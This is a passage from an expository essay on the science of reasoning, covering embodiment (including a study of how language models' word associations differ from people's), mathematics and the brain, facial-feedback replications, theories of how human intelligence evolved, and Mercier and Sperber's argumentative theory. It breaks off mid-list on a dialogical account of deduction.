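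The models trained on images did better mainly on ratings related to sight, which suggests that the images helped. But GPT-4 was also newer and generally more capable than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI has not published enough about its training to determine how much of the improvement came from the images.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models newer than these four programs. They asked the models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", as psychologists had earlier asked people to do. They then sorted the answers into types, such as bodily experience, emotion and verbal association, and checked whether models and people gave each type of answer for the same words. The correlation was at most 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations than people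 did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models did no better.

When the researchers instead asked directly how much a word relates to emotion, sensation and so on, the best model's answers had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with the roughly 0.87 that people would reach. The models evidently had much of the information but did not produce it unprompted as people do. Training to act as assistants may explain part of this, since models without that training were somewhat closer to people.

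These comparisons show that text contains a surprising amount of what people know about feelings, but less of what they know about smells and movements. They don't show whether reasoning requires a body, because someone who has never smelled a rose would also rate it oddly and might still reason well about justice.

### Mathematics and logic

Studies of mathematics and logic count against the idea that people use language itself to think abstractly, even if blind people learn about colour from conversation. In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned professional mathematicians while they judged whether spoken statements were true, false or meaningless. Mathematical statements activated areas at the sides and front of the brain that also respond to simple numbers and are largely separate from the areas that process sentences. In 2009 Martin Monti, Lawrence Parsons and Daniel Osherson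 found a similar separation for logic. Inferences that depended on words such as "if" and "or" activated different areas from inferences that depended on grammar, such as recognising that two sentences describe the same gift.

Brain damage can impair language without removing the ability to do arithmetic. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men whose language loss was so severe that they could not reliably tell who was doing what to whom in a sentence about a hunter and a lion. They could still tell 5 − 12 from 12 − 5 and solve sums with brackets.

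Mathematics may still depend on the body. Some of the brain areas that mathematicians use lie close to areas that help people locate objects and guide their hands, as defenders of the reuse thesis would expect. But mathematics doesn't seem to require sight. In 2018 Amalric and colleagues scanned three blind mathematicians, one of them blind from birth, and found activity in much the same network as in sighted mathematicians.

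The reuse thesis is therefore too strong if it means that each idea depends on a particular sense, or that people must rehearse a movement to understand a sentence about it. The evidence fits well with the milder claim that bodily experience of some kind helps most people acquire their concepts and often accompanies their thinking. However, Mahon and Caramazza could accept most of this milder claim.

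### Smiles and warm cups

Exhaustion, fever and alcohol affect people's judgement. Defenders of the influence thesis claim that much slighter bodily changes also affect it, and that the effect of each change fits the change's meaning.

In 1988 Fritz Strack and colleagues reported that people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which pulls the face into something like a smile, than while holding it between their lips. Seventeen laboratories failed to reproduce this in 2016. Supporters and critics of the idea, including Strack, then designed a new test together, which Coles, March and colleagues (2022) reported in *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*. The 3,878 participants came from 19 countries. Some copied a photograph of a smiling actor, some followed instructions to move particular facial muscles, and others held a pen in their teeth. Each person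 also made a neutral face or, in the pen group, held the pen between the lips. About half looked at pleasant pictures during these tasks.

The main analysis covered only 1,504 people, mostly because the researchers excluded anyone who showed even slight suspicion of the experiment's purpose. On a seven-point scale, people felt 0.49 points happier after copying a smile than after a neutral face, and 0.40 points happier after moving the muscles on instruction. The difference with the pen was 0.04 points, which could easily be chance. For comparison, looking at the pleasant pictures raised happiness by about 0.30 points.

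People who posed a smile also reported more happiness than after unrelated filler tasks, which suggests that the effect was not just due to a dislike of holding a neutral face. Medical Xpress' *Study shows that a posed smile can improve mood* (2022) suggests that the pen may have failed because it makes people clench their teeth. In the same article, Coles concludes that the conscious experience of emotion must be based at least partly on bodily sensations. This does not follow from the results, because a person who notices that she is smiling might infer that she is fairly happy.

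Feeling slightly happier is also not the same as judging differently. In 2008 Lawrence Williams and John Bargh tested judgement more directly, using a metaphor of the kind that interested Lakoff and Johnson. They reported that people who had briefly held a cup of hot coffee judged a stranger to have a warmer personality than people who had held iced coffee did. In 2019 Christopher Chabris and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people and found no such effect. The action-sentence effect, which would have been another case of the body influencing judgement, also failed to replicate.

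A deliberate smile probably lifts people's mood a little, but there is no comparably solid evidence that small bodily changes alter their judgements to match. Even if Damasio is right about bodily markers, they would not be an exception, because they arise from the option a person is considering, not from an object she happens to be holding.

### Having something at stake

The enactive thesis goes back to *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Later enactivists, among them Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo, developed an argument that runs roughly as follows:

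1. A living cell continually rebuilds itself from the materials around it, and it dies if it stops.
2. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell itself. Sugar is only a molecule, but for a bacterium that lives on it, sugar is food.
3. The cell must also respond to whether things are getting better or worse for it, as a bacterium does when it swims towards more sugar. Di Paolo added this step in 2005, because a cell that merely stayed alive would be either alive or dead, with no better or worse in between.
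4. A creature that does this has a point of view, in a very simple form, and human minds are far more elaborate versions of the same thing.

A thermostat responds when the temperature leaves a set level, but it does not break if the room stays cold. An enactivist will say the cold therefore matters only to the people who live there. Some philosophers use the same reasoning to argue that machines without bodies cannot have goals of their own.

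The last step is doubtful. Rain is good for an oak, and oaks respond to drought, but most people would hesitate to say that an oak has a point of view. If it doesn't, then having survival at stake is not enough to give an organism one, and enactivists have to say what else is needed. People also pursue goals that threaten their survival. A hunger striker, for example, plainly has a point of view but refuses to eat. Enactivists can reply that people also maintain habits, relationships and a sense of who they are, and that these can be at stake too. This reply is sensible, but it makes bodily survival less central than in the original argument.

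Enactivists hold that perception depends on learning how sensations change as one moves, an idea that can be tested. Newen and Gallagher describe a device that turned the picture from a head-mounted camera into touches on a blind person's skin or tongue. After some hours of practice, wearers could recognise the shapes of a table and chairs, but only if they moved the camera themselves. In another experiment, people wore a belt that always vibrated on the side facing north, and after seven weeks eight of the nine sighted wearers said they had developed a new sense of space. These results are good evidence that movement matters for learning to perceive. But they concern perception, and a person could accept them without believing that only living things have a point of view.

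Cases of paralysis limit what an enactivist can claim about thinking. At the meeting that Millhouse and colleagues describe, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that patients given muscle-blocking drugs can be unable to move at all yet remain conscious and able to think. Another participant mentioned people with locked-in syndrome who have written books by blinking. Thinking evidently does not require much movement at the time. But these patients had moved for years before being paralysed and were alive throughout, so their cases do not contradict the enactive thesis itself.

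It is hard to imagine a patient whose case could settle whether abstract thought depends on having a living body. Every creature that is agreed to have a point of view is alive, so researchers have no nonliving case for comparison, and they cannot remove what is at stake for an animal without killing it. Newen and Gallagher distinguish what a thing needs in order to run from what makes it the thing it is. A car with an empty tank is still a car, but a motor is part of what makes it one. Experiments are good at finding what a thing needs in order to run. An enactivist thinks that being alive is more like the motor, but her opponent could accept every experimental result so far and still say it is like the fuel.

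## Was human intelligence shaped more by social life or by practical problems?

Chimpanzees are living animals with senses and hands similar to ours, so having a body cannot explain why only humans build ships and prove theorems. Human thinking must have changed in the roughly six million years since the two lineages separated. The function claim, that reasoning evolved for social purposes, is partly a claim about what caused that change. Most researchers accept that getting food and living with others both mattered, but they disagree about whether our ancestors prospered mainly because individuals could work things out or because people could learn from one another and cooperate. Their theories concern intelligence in general, which includes learning and unconscious inference as well as reasoning.

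### Working things out

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, thought it could not explain the human mind. He argued that hunter-gatherers had brains nearly as good as a philosopher's but no use for philosophy, so a higher intelligence must have guided human evolution. In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker answers that hunter-gatherers need a great deal of intelligence.

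Pinker builds on a 1987 proposal by John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has usually evolved a defence such as speed, armour or poison. Most predators can overcome a new defence only by evolving, which takes many generations. A person who understands cause and effect can invent a trap in an afternoon, before the prey can evolve a response. Tooby and DeVore called this way of living the *cognitive niche*.

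One of Pinker's examples is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance and fan smoke into it. Smoke rising elsewhere reveals the other entrances, which they seal. Once, after the hunters had dug several holes and found nothing, a man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the ground for the sound of the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at the first attempt.

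In Pinker's account, living like this depended on other people. Some of the hunters' knowledge came from earlier generations, and the hunt required several people who could talk to one another. He argues that know-how, cooperation and language evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Unlike giving away a fish, teaching someone to fish leaves the giver still able to fish, so people can share knowledge with little loss to themselves, and others have reason to repay them.

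He answers Wallace by arguing that people later applied the same abilities to abstract subjects by analogy, an idea he takes partly from Lakoff and Johnson's work on metaphor. For example, if a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, he is no longer in Paris. By the same form of inference, if a house goes from Michael to Lisa, Michael no longer owns it.

### Copying what works

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at causal reasoning, but deny that this explains how humans came to live almost everywhere. They argue that people prosper by copying knowledge that no individual could invent.

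Their best-known case is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which left Britain in 1845 with two ships and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short, the men set out on foot, and all of them died. Yet Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". They knew how to sew waterproof boots, heat a snow house with seal fat, and catch a seal by laying a bit of down over its breathing hole and waiting for it to move. Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to learn these skills, but they did not work out enough to survive. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik, and brought his crew through safely.

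The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six, and lead from tinned food may have weakened Franklin's crews. The Polar Inuit of Greenland provide better evidence because they already knew the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed their older and more knowledgeable members, and the group lost its kayaks, fish spears and bows. The survivors remembered these things but could not make them. They went without them for about 40 years while their numbers fell, then adopted all of them at once when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived.

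It may seem obvious that copying helps a group, since it spares most people the cost of discovery. Boyd and colleagues argue that this saving alone does not help the group in the long run. Some invented numbers show why:

1. Suppose a good hunting method is worth 10 units, and working it out costs 4. Someone who works it out is left with 6.
2. The first copier gets the same method for nothing and keeps all 10, so copying spreads.
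3. As it spreads, more people copy from other copiers. Their methods are then more likely to be out of date, or to come from a place with different animals.
4. Copying stops spreading when only six copied methods in ten still work. A copier now gets 6 on average, which is what everyone had before anyone copied.

Copying therefore makes a group better off only if it also leads to better methods. This can happen if people copy only when a problem is too hard for them, if they slightly improve what they copy and pass it on, or if they copy whoever is most successful. A man whose uncle's bow shoots farther may copy its thickness, taper and plaited sinew, even if only the plaiting adds range. Over generations, this can produce a better bow than any of its makers could have designed.

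People can also benefit from a practice without knowing why it works. In some Fijian communities, pregnant women avoid certain fish, which protects them from toxins, but they give different explanations for the taboo. If someone had worked out the danger and taught it to the others, as the cognitive account suggests, we would expect the women to give the same explanation.

### Toddlers and apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better than apes at every kind of task. If evolution specialised humans for learning from others, young children should be ahead mainly at social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The percentages of correct responses included these:

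| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86 | 10 | 7 |

The overall scores fit the cultural account, but a few tasks strongly influenced them. Learning by watching was tested with only three problems, yet without it the gap between children and chimpanzees on the social tasks would shrink from 38 points to about 20. The children also did better than both kinds of ape at three of the four tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may therefore be distinctive in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would fit Pinker's account at least as well as the cultural one.

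The tests may also have missed important differences. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reported that macaques and baboons scored much like apes, despite having much smaller brains. If the tests cannot distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, then equal scores for chimpanzees and toddlers on the physical tasks are weak evidence that they reason equally well about physical problems.

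Both sides can also explain what happens later in childhood. By age ten, the average age of these chimpanzees, children are far ahead of them on physical problems too. Herrmann and colleagues would credit what the children have learned from other people, while Pinker could say that the children's causal reasoning has matured.

### Copying useless steps

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four how to get a reward out of two boxes, one opaque and one transparent. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which led only to a barrier, and then opened a door at the front and pulled out the reward. Anyone watching the transparent box could see that the first step did nothing.

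Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box typically made 59 per cent of their pokes in the useless hole, but only 6 per cent once they moved to the transparent box. Children who had the boxes in the same order went from 71 to 80 per cent. The experimenter had told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, and had left the room.

Psychologists call copying steps that visibly achieve nothing *over-imitation*. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), researchers have found it in adults as well as children, but not in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans. The habit wastes time with a puzzle box, but it would help someone learning to sew waterproof boots, because a step that looks pointless may keep the feet dry. The children may also have been reasoning about the adult demonstrator. Horner and Whiten suggest that when the children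 saw her repeat the useless step, they concluded that she meant to do it.

Not all children copy so faithfully. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, gave a similar transparent box to Aka hunter-gatherers and their farming neighbours, the Ngandu, in the Central African Republic. Among children aged four to seven who got the reward out, 60 per cent of the Aka skipped every useless step, compared with 15 per cent of the Ngandu and none of the British children of similar age in earlier experiments. The Aka value autonomy highly and treat people of all ages as equals, so their children may feel less obliged to copy adults.

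These percentages come from only 15 Aka and 13 Ngandu children, and results from other foragers differ. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* describes experiments in which San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal Australian children over-imitated as often as children in Brisbane. Berl and Hewlett reply that those communities have had much more contact with Western societies.

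Aka children become skilled foragers, so copying every step at age five cannot be necessary for learning a forager's way of life. But nearly all the Aka adults did copy useless steps, so the tendency may appear later among the Aka. It is also unclear how well a puzzle box represents cultural learning. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, point out that few experiments involve anything like a ritual, which has no visible result, and that many give a child who taps the box once the same score as one who taps it five times.

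### Joint goals and shared childcare

Michael Tomasello, who worked on the comparison of toddlers and apes, thinks that human social skills came from working together. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, criticise his theory but summarise it roughly as follows:

1. About 400,000 years ago, changes in the climate forced early humans to hunt and scavenge large animals in twos and threes. They could not get enough food without partners.
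2. Partners needed a joint goal that each knew the other shared, and they had to keep track of each other's point of view. Tomasello calls this *joint intentionality*.
3. By about 150,000 years ago, groups had grown so large that people had to cooperate with strangers. They came to rely on conventions and norms that applied to everyone in the group, which Tomasello calls *collective intentionality*.

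Tomasello uses these steps to explain objective thought. A hunter who shares a goal with a partner learns that the same animal looks different from where the partner stands. A member of a larger group learns to ask how things would look to anyone, which is close to asking how they really are. In his account, objective thought therefore grows out of joint goals. Singer similarly thinks that people move towards an impartial view in ethics because they have to justify themselves to a group.

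Sauciuc and Persson dispute Tomasello's sharp line between humans and other apes. Chimpanzees are more likely to call out about a threat when their companions seem unaware of it. Apes raised among people often understand pointing, and others can learn to follow it after about a dozen trials. A comparison of infants in three human and three chimpanzee settings found that the two species overlapped in how they shared attention with companions. This is good evidence that the difference is one of degree, but it does not show whether joint goals came before objective thought. Fossils and stone tools cannot show that either, because they do not record what two hunters knew about each other's thoughts.

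In her 2009 book *Mothers and Others*, the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that shared childcare selected for an interest in other people's minds and an ability to read them. A chimpanzee mother rarely lets anyone else hold her newborn, but mothers in many foraging societies hand their babies to grandmothers, sisters and friends, and rely on others to help feed them. They need the help because human children take so long to support themselves. Pinker cites evidence that hunter-gatherer men eat more than they bring home until they are 18. In Hrdy's account, a baby who depends on several people must judge who is willing to help and win them over, and babies who were good at this were more likely to survive.

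Marmosets also share childcare, but they show nothing like the human ability to infer what others think and feel. Hrdy can answer that our ancestors already had the intelligence of apes when they began to share childcare, which she thinks happened nearly two million years ago, in *Homo erectus*. Herrmann and colleagues think the crucial social skills came later, partly because *Homo erectus* left few signs of cultural differences between groups. But those skills include the ones needed for culture, and babies could have become good at attracting care long before adults developed elaborate traditions.

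### Groups, fruit and brain size

Robin Dunbar's *social brain hypothesis* is that primates evolved large brains mainly to manage their relationships with one another. An animal in a large group has to keep track of its own friends and rivals and of who is allied with whom. In 1992 Dunbar reported that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain. According to *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, his data showed no relationship between relative neocortex size and the amount of fruit in a species' diet.

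DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, found the opposite using many more species and newer statistical methods. After they accounted for body size and the similarity between closely related species, fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, while several measures of social life did not predict brain size.

The link with fruit has at least two explanations. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may favor intelligence. Fruit also provides more energy than leaves, so its only role may be to fuel a large brain. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) describes a similar theory about humans, in which a better diet allowed a smaller gut, leaving more energy for a larger brain. If fruit only supplies the energy, social life could still be the reason large brains evolved.

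DeCasien and colleagues studied the size of the whole brain, while Dunbar's hypothesis concerned the neocortex. Group size is a crude measure of social complexity, because a herd can be large without its members having complicated relationships. In 2017 Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton showed that the results of such analyses can depend on which dataset researchers use.

Living in a group may even reduce the need for intelligence. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* that companions can remove uncertainty as well as create it. For example, an animal that can follow others to food does not have to remember where the food is. Comparisons of brain size across primates are therefore weak evidence for either side, and weaker still about humans, a single and very unusual species.

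### Copying takes inference

The strongest evidence for the cultural account is cases where people could not work out something they badly needed, as with the Polar Inuit, or benefited from something they did not understand, as with the Fijian taboos. The man who thought of the vine better supports the cognitive account, since he seems to have solved the problem on the spot. Most other findings fit both accounts. A long childhood, for instance, gives people time to practise causal reasoning and to copy their elders.

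Boyd and colleagues describe an invention that involved both social life and practical problem-solving. When guns reached West Greenland, Inuit hunters could not fire them from kayaks, because the boats veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which did not help, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, like the rudder of a European ship. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but they were embarrassed by their crude rudders and hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to steady the kayak well enough for shooting. Hunters improved the design over the next 50 years. Reimer was reasoning about causes, but he borrowed his best idea from foreigners, and the younger hunters found the version that worked by accident.

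Copying well also requires intelligence. A learner has to judge whom to copy and what that person is trying to do. Boyd and colleagues accept that causal understanding helps people ignore irrelevant details, such as the colour of a bow. There must also be something worth copying. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) reports that social learning took hold reliably only among agents of intermediate ability, because less capable agents gave one another poor information and more capable ones had little need to copy. Our ancestors may therefore have had to become fairly good at solving problems alone before they could improve by learning from one another.

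## Is reasoning for finding the truth or for persuading others?

Learning from other people is risky, because they may be mistaken or lying. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think this risk explains why humans reason. Their version of the function claim, the *argumentative theory*, is that reasoning evolved mainly to produce and judge arguments. They set it out in their 2011 article and developed it in a 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*.

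### From trust to argument

People can make an inference without considering an argument, which is a conclusion together with reasons for accepting it. For example, a woman who hears a key in the front door infers that her husband is home. If someone doubts her, she can give an argument, such as that nobody else has a key. Mercier and Sperber hold that she then relies on an intuitive sense of which reasons support which conclusions. Similarly, most people find Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" convincing at once, though philosophers still dispute why it is a good argument. In their view, reasoning is a kind of intuitive inference about reasons, rather than something above intuition that corrects it.

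Mercier and Sperber explain how such an ability could have evolved roughly as follows:

1. Communication lasts only if it benefits both sides. If speakers misled listeners too often, people would stop listening.
2. Few messages prove their own honesty. Someone who says "I am not mute" must be telling the truth, but someone who says there are deer across the river may not be.
3. Listeners therefore need to filter what they hear, which Mercier and Sperber call *epistemic vigilance*. They can judge how competent and well-meaning the speaker is, and they can check whether the message fits what they already believe.
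4. A listener who did only this would miss a lot of useful information, because she would reject any surprising claim from a person she had no special reason to trust.
5. The speaker can start from things she already accepts and show that it would be inconsistent to accept them and reject his conclusion. She can then judge the argument without having to trust him.

In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier describes a woman who plans to take one underground line and ignores a friend who tells her to take another. She will probably change her plans if he adds that the first line wasn't working that morning. Unlike Tomasello, who traced objective thought to partners with a shared goal, Mercier traces reasoning to people who disagree.

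The 2017 book focuses more on the reasons people give for their own behavior, which help them protect their reputations. Mercier now calls the wider version the *interactionist theory*.

Mercier and Sperber admit that archaeologists could hardly find evidence of early humans arguing. They therefore test the theory by asking whether reasoning works today as it should if it evolved for argument. Three of their predictions are:

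- People who look for reasons will mostly find reasons for their own side.
- They will accept weak arguments from themselves but demand good ones from people they disagree with.
- They will reason better in groups that disagree than they do alone.

### The four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test of reasoning in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

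Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule, so:

- **E** must be turned over, because there could be an odd number on the back.
- **K** can stay, because the rule does not mention consonants.
- **4** can stay too. A vowel on the back would fit the rule, and a consonant would not break it.
- **7** must be turned over, because there could be a vowel on the back.

Only about 10 per cent of people choose E and 7. A common mistake is to choose E and 4. Jonathan Evans found that people make the same choice when the rule is that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number on the other side, which makes E and 4 the correct cards. People seem to pick the cards that the rule mentions, rather than cards that would confirm it, and look for reasons afterwards.

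People can do much better alone when the rule is familiar. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to imagine checking whether people in a bar were obeying the drinking-age law. About three quarters correctly chose to check the beer drinker's age and the under-age person's drink. Mercier and Sperber can say that the students could find the right cards by intuition, so they had little need to reason.

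Mercier and Sperber report that about 80 per cent of groups solved the task with the original letters and numbers. This figure comes from a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, and applies to groups whose members had first tried the task alone. Across all the groups in the experiment, which had five or six members each, the success rate was 75 per cent.

Some simple arithmetic shows how surprising this is. If one person in ten can solve the problem, the chance that a group of five contains at least one solver is

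1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41,

and for a group of six it is about 0.47. Even if every solver convinced everyone else, fewer than half of the groups should have succeeded. Some groups probably found an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

Mercier and Sperber argue that the others did not simply defer to whoever seemed cleverest, since in transcripts of such discussions most people changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong. Extra motivation does not seem to explain the improvement either, since paying people for correct answers does not help much. In a commentary published with the 2011 article, Drew Khlentzos and Bruce Stevenson offer a simpler explanation, that a group has more ideas to choose from. This is probably part of the answer, and it would be true whether or not reasoning evolved for argument.

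### Favouring one's own side

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the reasoner wants to reach. Peter Ditto and colleagues studied it with a fake medical test, in which people put saliva on a strip of paper whose colour supposedly showed whether they had an unhealthy enzyme deficiency. The researchers also told them how often the test wrongly reported a deficiency. When this error rate was high, people with bad results used it to dismiss the test, while people with good results gave it little weight. Mercier and Sperber point out that the people with bad results looked for reasons to doubt them, so this was not plain wishful thinking.

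A 2002 experiment with the cards found something similar. Some people had to test a rule that attributed an unflattering trait to everyone in their own group. More than half of them chose the right cards, compared with under 20 per cent of people who had no reason to want the rule to be wrong. People can evidently look for counterexamples when they want to find them. Jonathan Haidt and researchers who study political opinion have described the same habit in moral and political argument.

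It is less clear that the bias helps anyone persuade. Christopher Wolfe describes experiments in which he and Anne Britt told students which side of an issue to defend in an essay. Students ignored the opposing case just as often when they agreed with it. Readers, however, found arguments more convincing when the writer mentioned and answered the other side's points. This is odd if people are biased because bias helps them win arguments.

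Mercier answers that speakers do not need to anticipate every objection. A listener could raise many, so it is easier to wait and see which ones she raises. This explains conversation well, but Mercier and Sperber also need to explain why people are biased when they think alone. They suggest that people are preparing for future arguments. Khlentzos and Stevenson reply that anyone preparing for an argument should think about the other side's objections too.

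Looking for arguments can also affect ordinary choices. In one experiment, people chose between a small heart-shaped chocolate and a larger, more expensive one shaped like a cockroach. Sixty-eight per cent chose the cockroach, although more than half thought they would enjoy the heart more. Mercier and Sperber think people chose the cockroach because size and price are easier to defend than a feeling of disgust. In another commentary, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran note that our ancestors would have done well to take the larger piece of food, so the reasoning may not have been so bad.

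### Rejecting one's own arguments

The second prediction is hard to test, because other people's arguments may be worse than one's own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by tricking people into judging their own arguments as if they were someone else's.

In the first experiment, 237 Americans solved five logic problems online and explained each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their earlier answer and a different answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers switched the answers, presenting each person's real answer and argument as somebody else's and the other answer as her own.

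Afterwards, 53 per cent said they had noticed. Of those who had not, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. The figure was 58 per cent in a second experiment with 174 people.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because some people may just have kept whatever answer they thought was theirs. The better evidence is that people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. In the first experiment, 66 per cent of those whose original answer was wrong rejected their argument for it, compared with 41 per cent of those whose answer was right. In the second, the figures were 69 and 43 per cent.

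People showed no such judgement when they produced the arguments themselves. In the second experiment, they gave a quick answer to each problem, then had to justify it and could change it. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, 13 per cent of those whose first answer was right and 17 per cent of those whose first answer was wrong changed it, which is not a reliable difference.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover article about the experiment, points out that the people who noticed the trick tended to have done well on the problems. The rest may not have been paying much attention, so it is risky to generalise from them, but inattention alone would not explain why they rejected more bad arguments than good ones. The experiment strongly supports the theory because its result was not already familiar, unlike much of the evidence in the 2011 article.

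People can also judge an argument separately from the person who gives it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people judged equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted. The source did not seem to affect their judgments.

But people are not always demanding when they judge arguments. Wolfe cites studies in which 37 per cent of university students failed to reject arguments that had no support. Mercier and Sperber also use research to show that strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones, but James Uleman and colleagues find some of it circular, because the researchers had sorted the arguments into strong and weak by testing them on people beforehand. The logic problems avoid this difficulty because their answers are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks.

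### Can a persuader ignore the truth?

Mercier reports that discussion improves answers to problems like these among French and Japanese students, Maya adults and children as young as five. It also helps with tasks that have less clear-cut answers, such as medical diagnosis and economic forecasting. Discussion works less well when everyone already agrees, since people then collect more reasons for the same opinion and may become more extreme. Group members must also share some interest in getting the answer right, so lawyers for opposite sides would be unlikely to convince each other.

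Several commentators think the success of groups counts against the theory. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran argue that if reasoning were for persuading, discussion should make people better at defending their opinions, not more willing to give them up. Robert Sternberg imagines two people who disagree about whether they are in danger. If the one who denies it is wrong, a bear may kill him before he has children, however brilliantly he argues.

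Mercier and Sperber reply that their critics have overlooked half of the theory. Speakers want to persuade, but listeners want accurate information, and arguments would be useless if listeners could not tell good ones from bad. Everyone both speaks and listens, so evolution would have favoured the ability to evaluate arguments as well as the ability to persuade. They also think people make most decisions by intuition, presumably including the decision to run from a bear.

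John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky ask why speakers would bother with good arguments when emotional appeals take less effort and often work better. Mercier and Sperber answer that these appeals benefit speakers only as long as listeners give in to them, and that listeners who care about being well informed are better off reasoning.

This reply makes the argumentative theory more plausible but less radical. Listeners reason to find the truth, so truth is no longer a side effect of reasoning. The remaining disagreement is over whether reasoning evolved to correct a person's own beliefs, as on the classical view, or to examine what other people tell her.

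### Thinking alone

People sometimes reason very well alone. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, before announcing a proof in 1993. Mercier and Sperber accept that this happens, but they regard science as a collective enterprise in which other people catch the mistakes. A serious gap in Wiles's proof did come to light when a colleague checked it, and he repaired it the following year with the help of his former student Richard Taylor, but he had worked out most of the proof on his own.

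Mercier and Sperber add that a few people learn to criticise their own ideas, and that others are lucky enough to be biased towards an idea that is right. Charles Darwin's bias towards natural selection may have driven him to explore it thoroughly, but the same bias would have served him badly if he had been wrong. Mercier and Heintz (2014), in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, extend the theory to scientists in general. They argue that scientists look for support for their own beliefs but judge other people's reasons well.

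Ordinary people also show some concern for logic when they are alone. Wim De Neys cites experiments in which people took longer over problems where the logical answer conflicted with their beliefs, even though they often got these problems wrong. Edward Stupple and Linden Ball report that people spend the most time on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Someone who only wanted support for her beliefs would have no reason to hesitate over such arguments. These delays suggest that people try to find the right answer even without an audience, though they don't show that people reason well alone.

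Critics also doubt that we can infer a function from what works well today. Opfer and Sloutsky point out that evidence that discussion improves reasoning does not show that reasoning evolved to improve discussion. Walking strengthens feet, to use Mercier and Sperber's own example, but that is not why we think feet are for walking. Mercier and Sperber concede that other theories can explain most of their findings individually, but they think their own is better because it explains reasoning's failures as well as its successes.

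Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran suggest another possibility, based on the work of the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky. People may learn to reason by taking part in conversations and then use the same method to think alone. Mercier and Sperber object that reasoning would not need the form of a dialogue if it served private thought, and that programmers do not normally give reasoning software that form. But programmers can choose any design, whereas a child who learned to reason from conversations would keep their form even if it was not the best one for thinking alone.

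### Deduction as a dialogue

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes has developed a similar idea about *deduction*, which is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Much everyday reasoning is not like this. Chater and Oaksford (2021), in *Reasoning and argumentation*, describe how psychologists since 1994 have increasingly studied it as common-sense reasoning under uncertainty. Dutilh Novaes therefore asks why anyone developed such a demanding way to reason. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), she answers with a dialogue between two imaginary characters, Prover and Skeptic:

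1. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises. Skeptic does not have to believe them.
2. Prover states something that she thinks follows from them.
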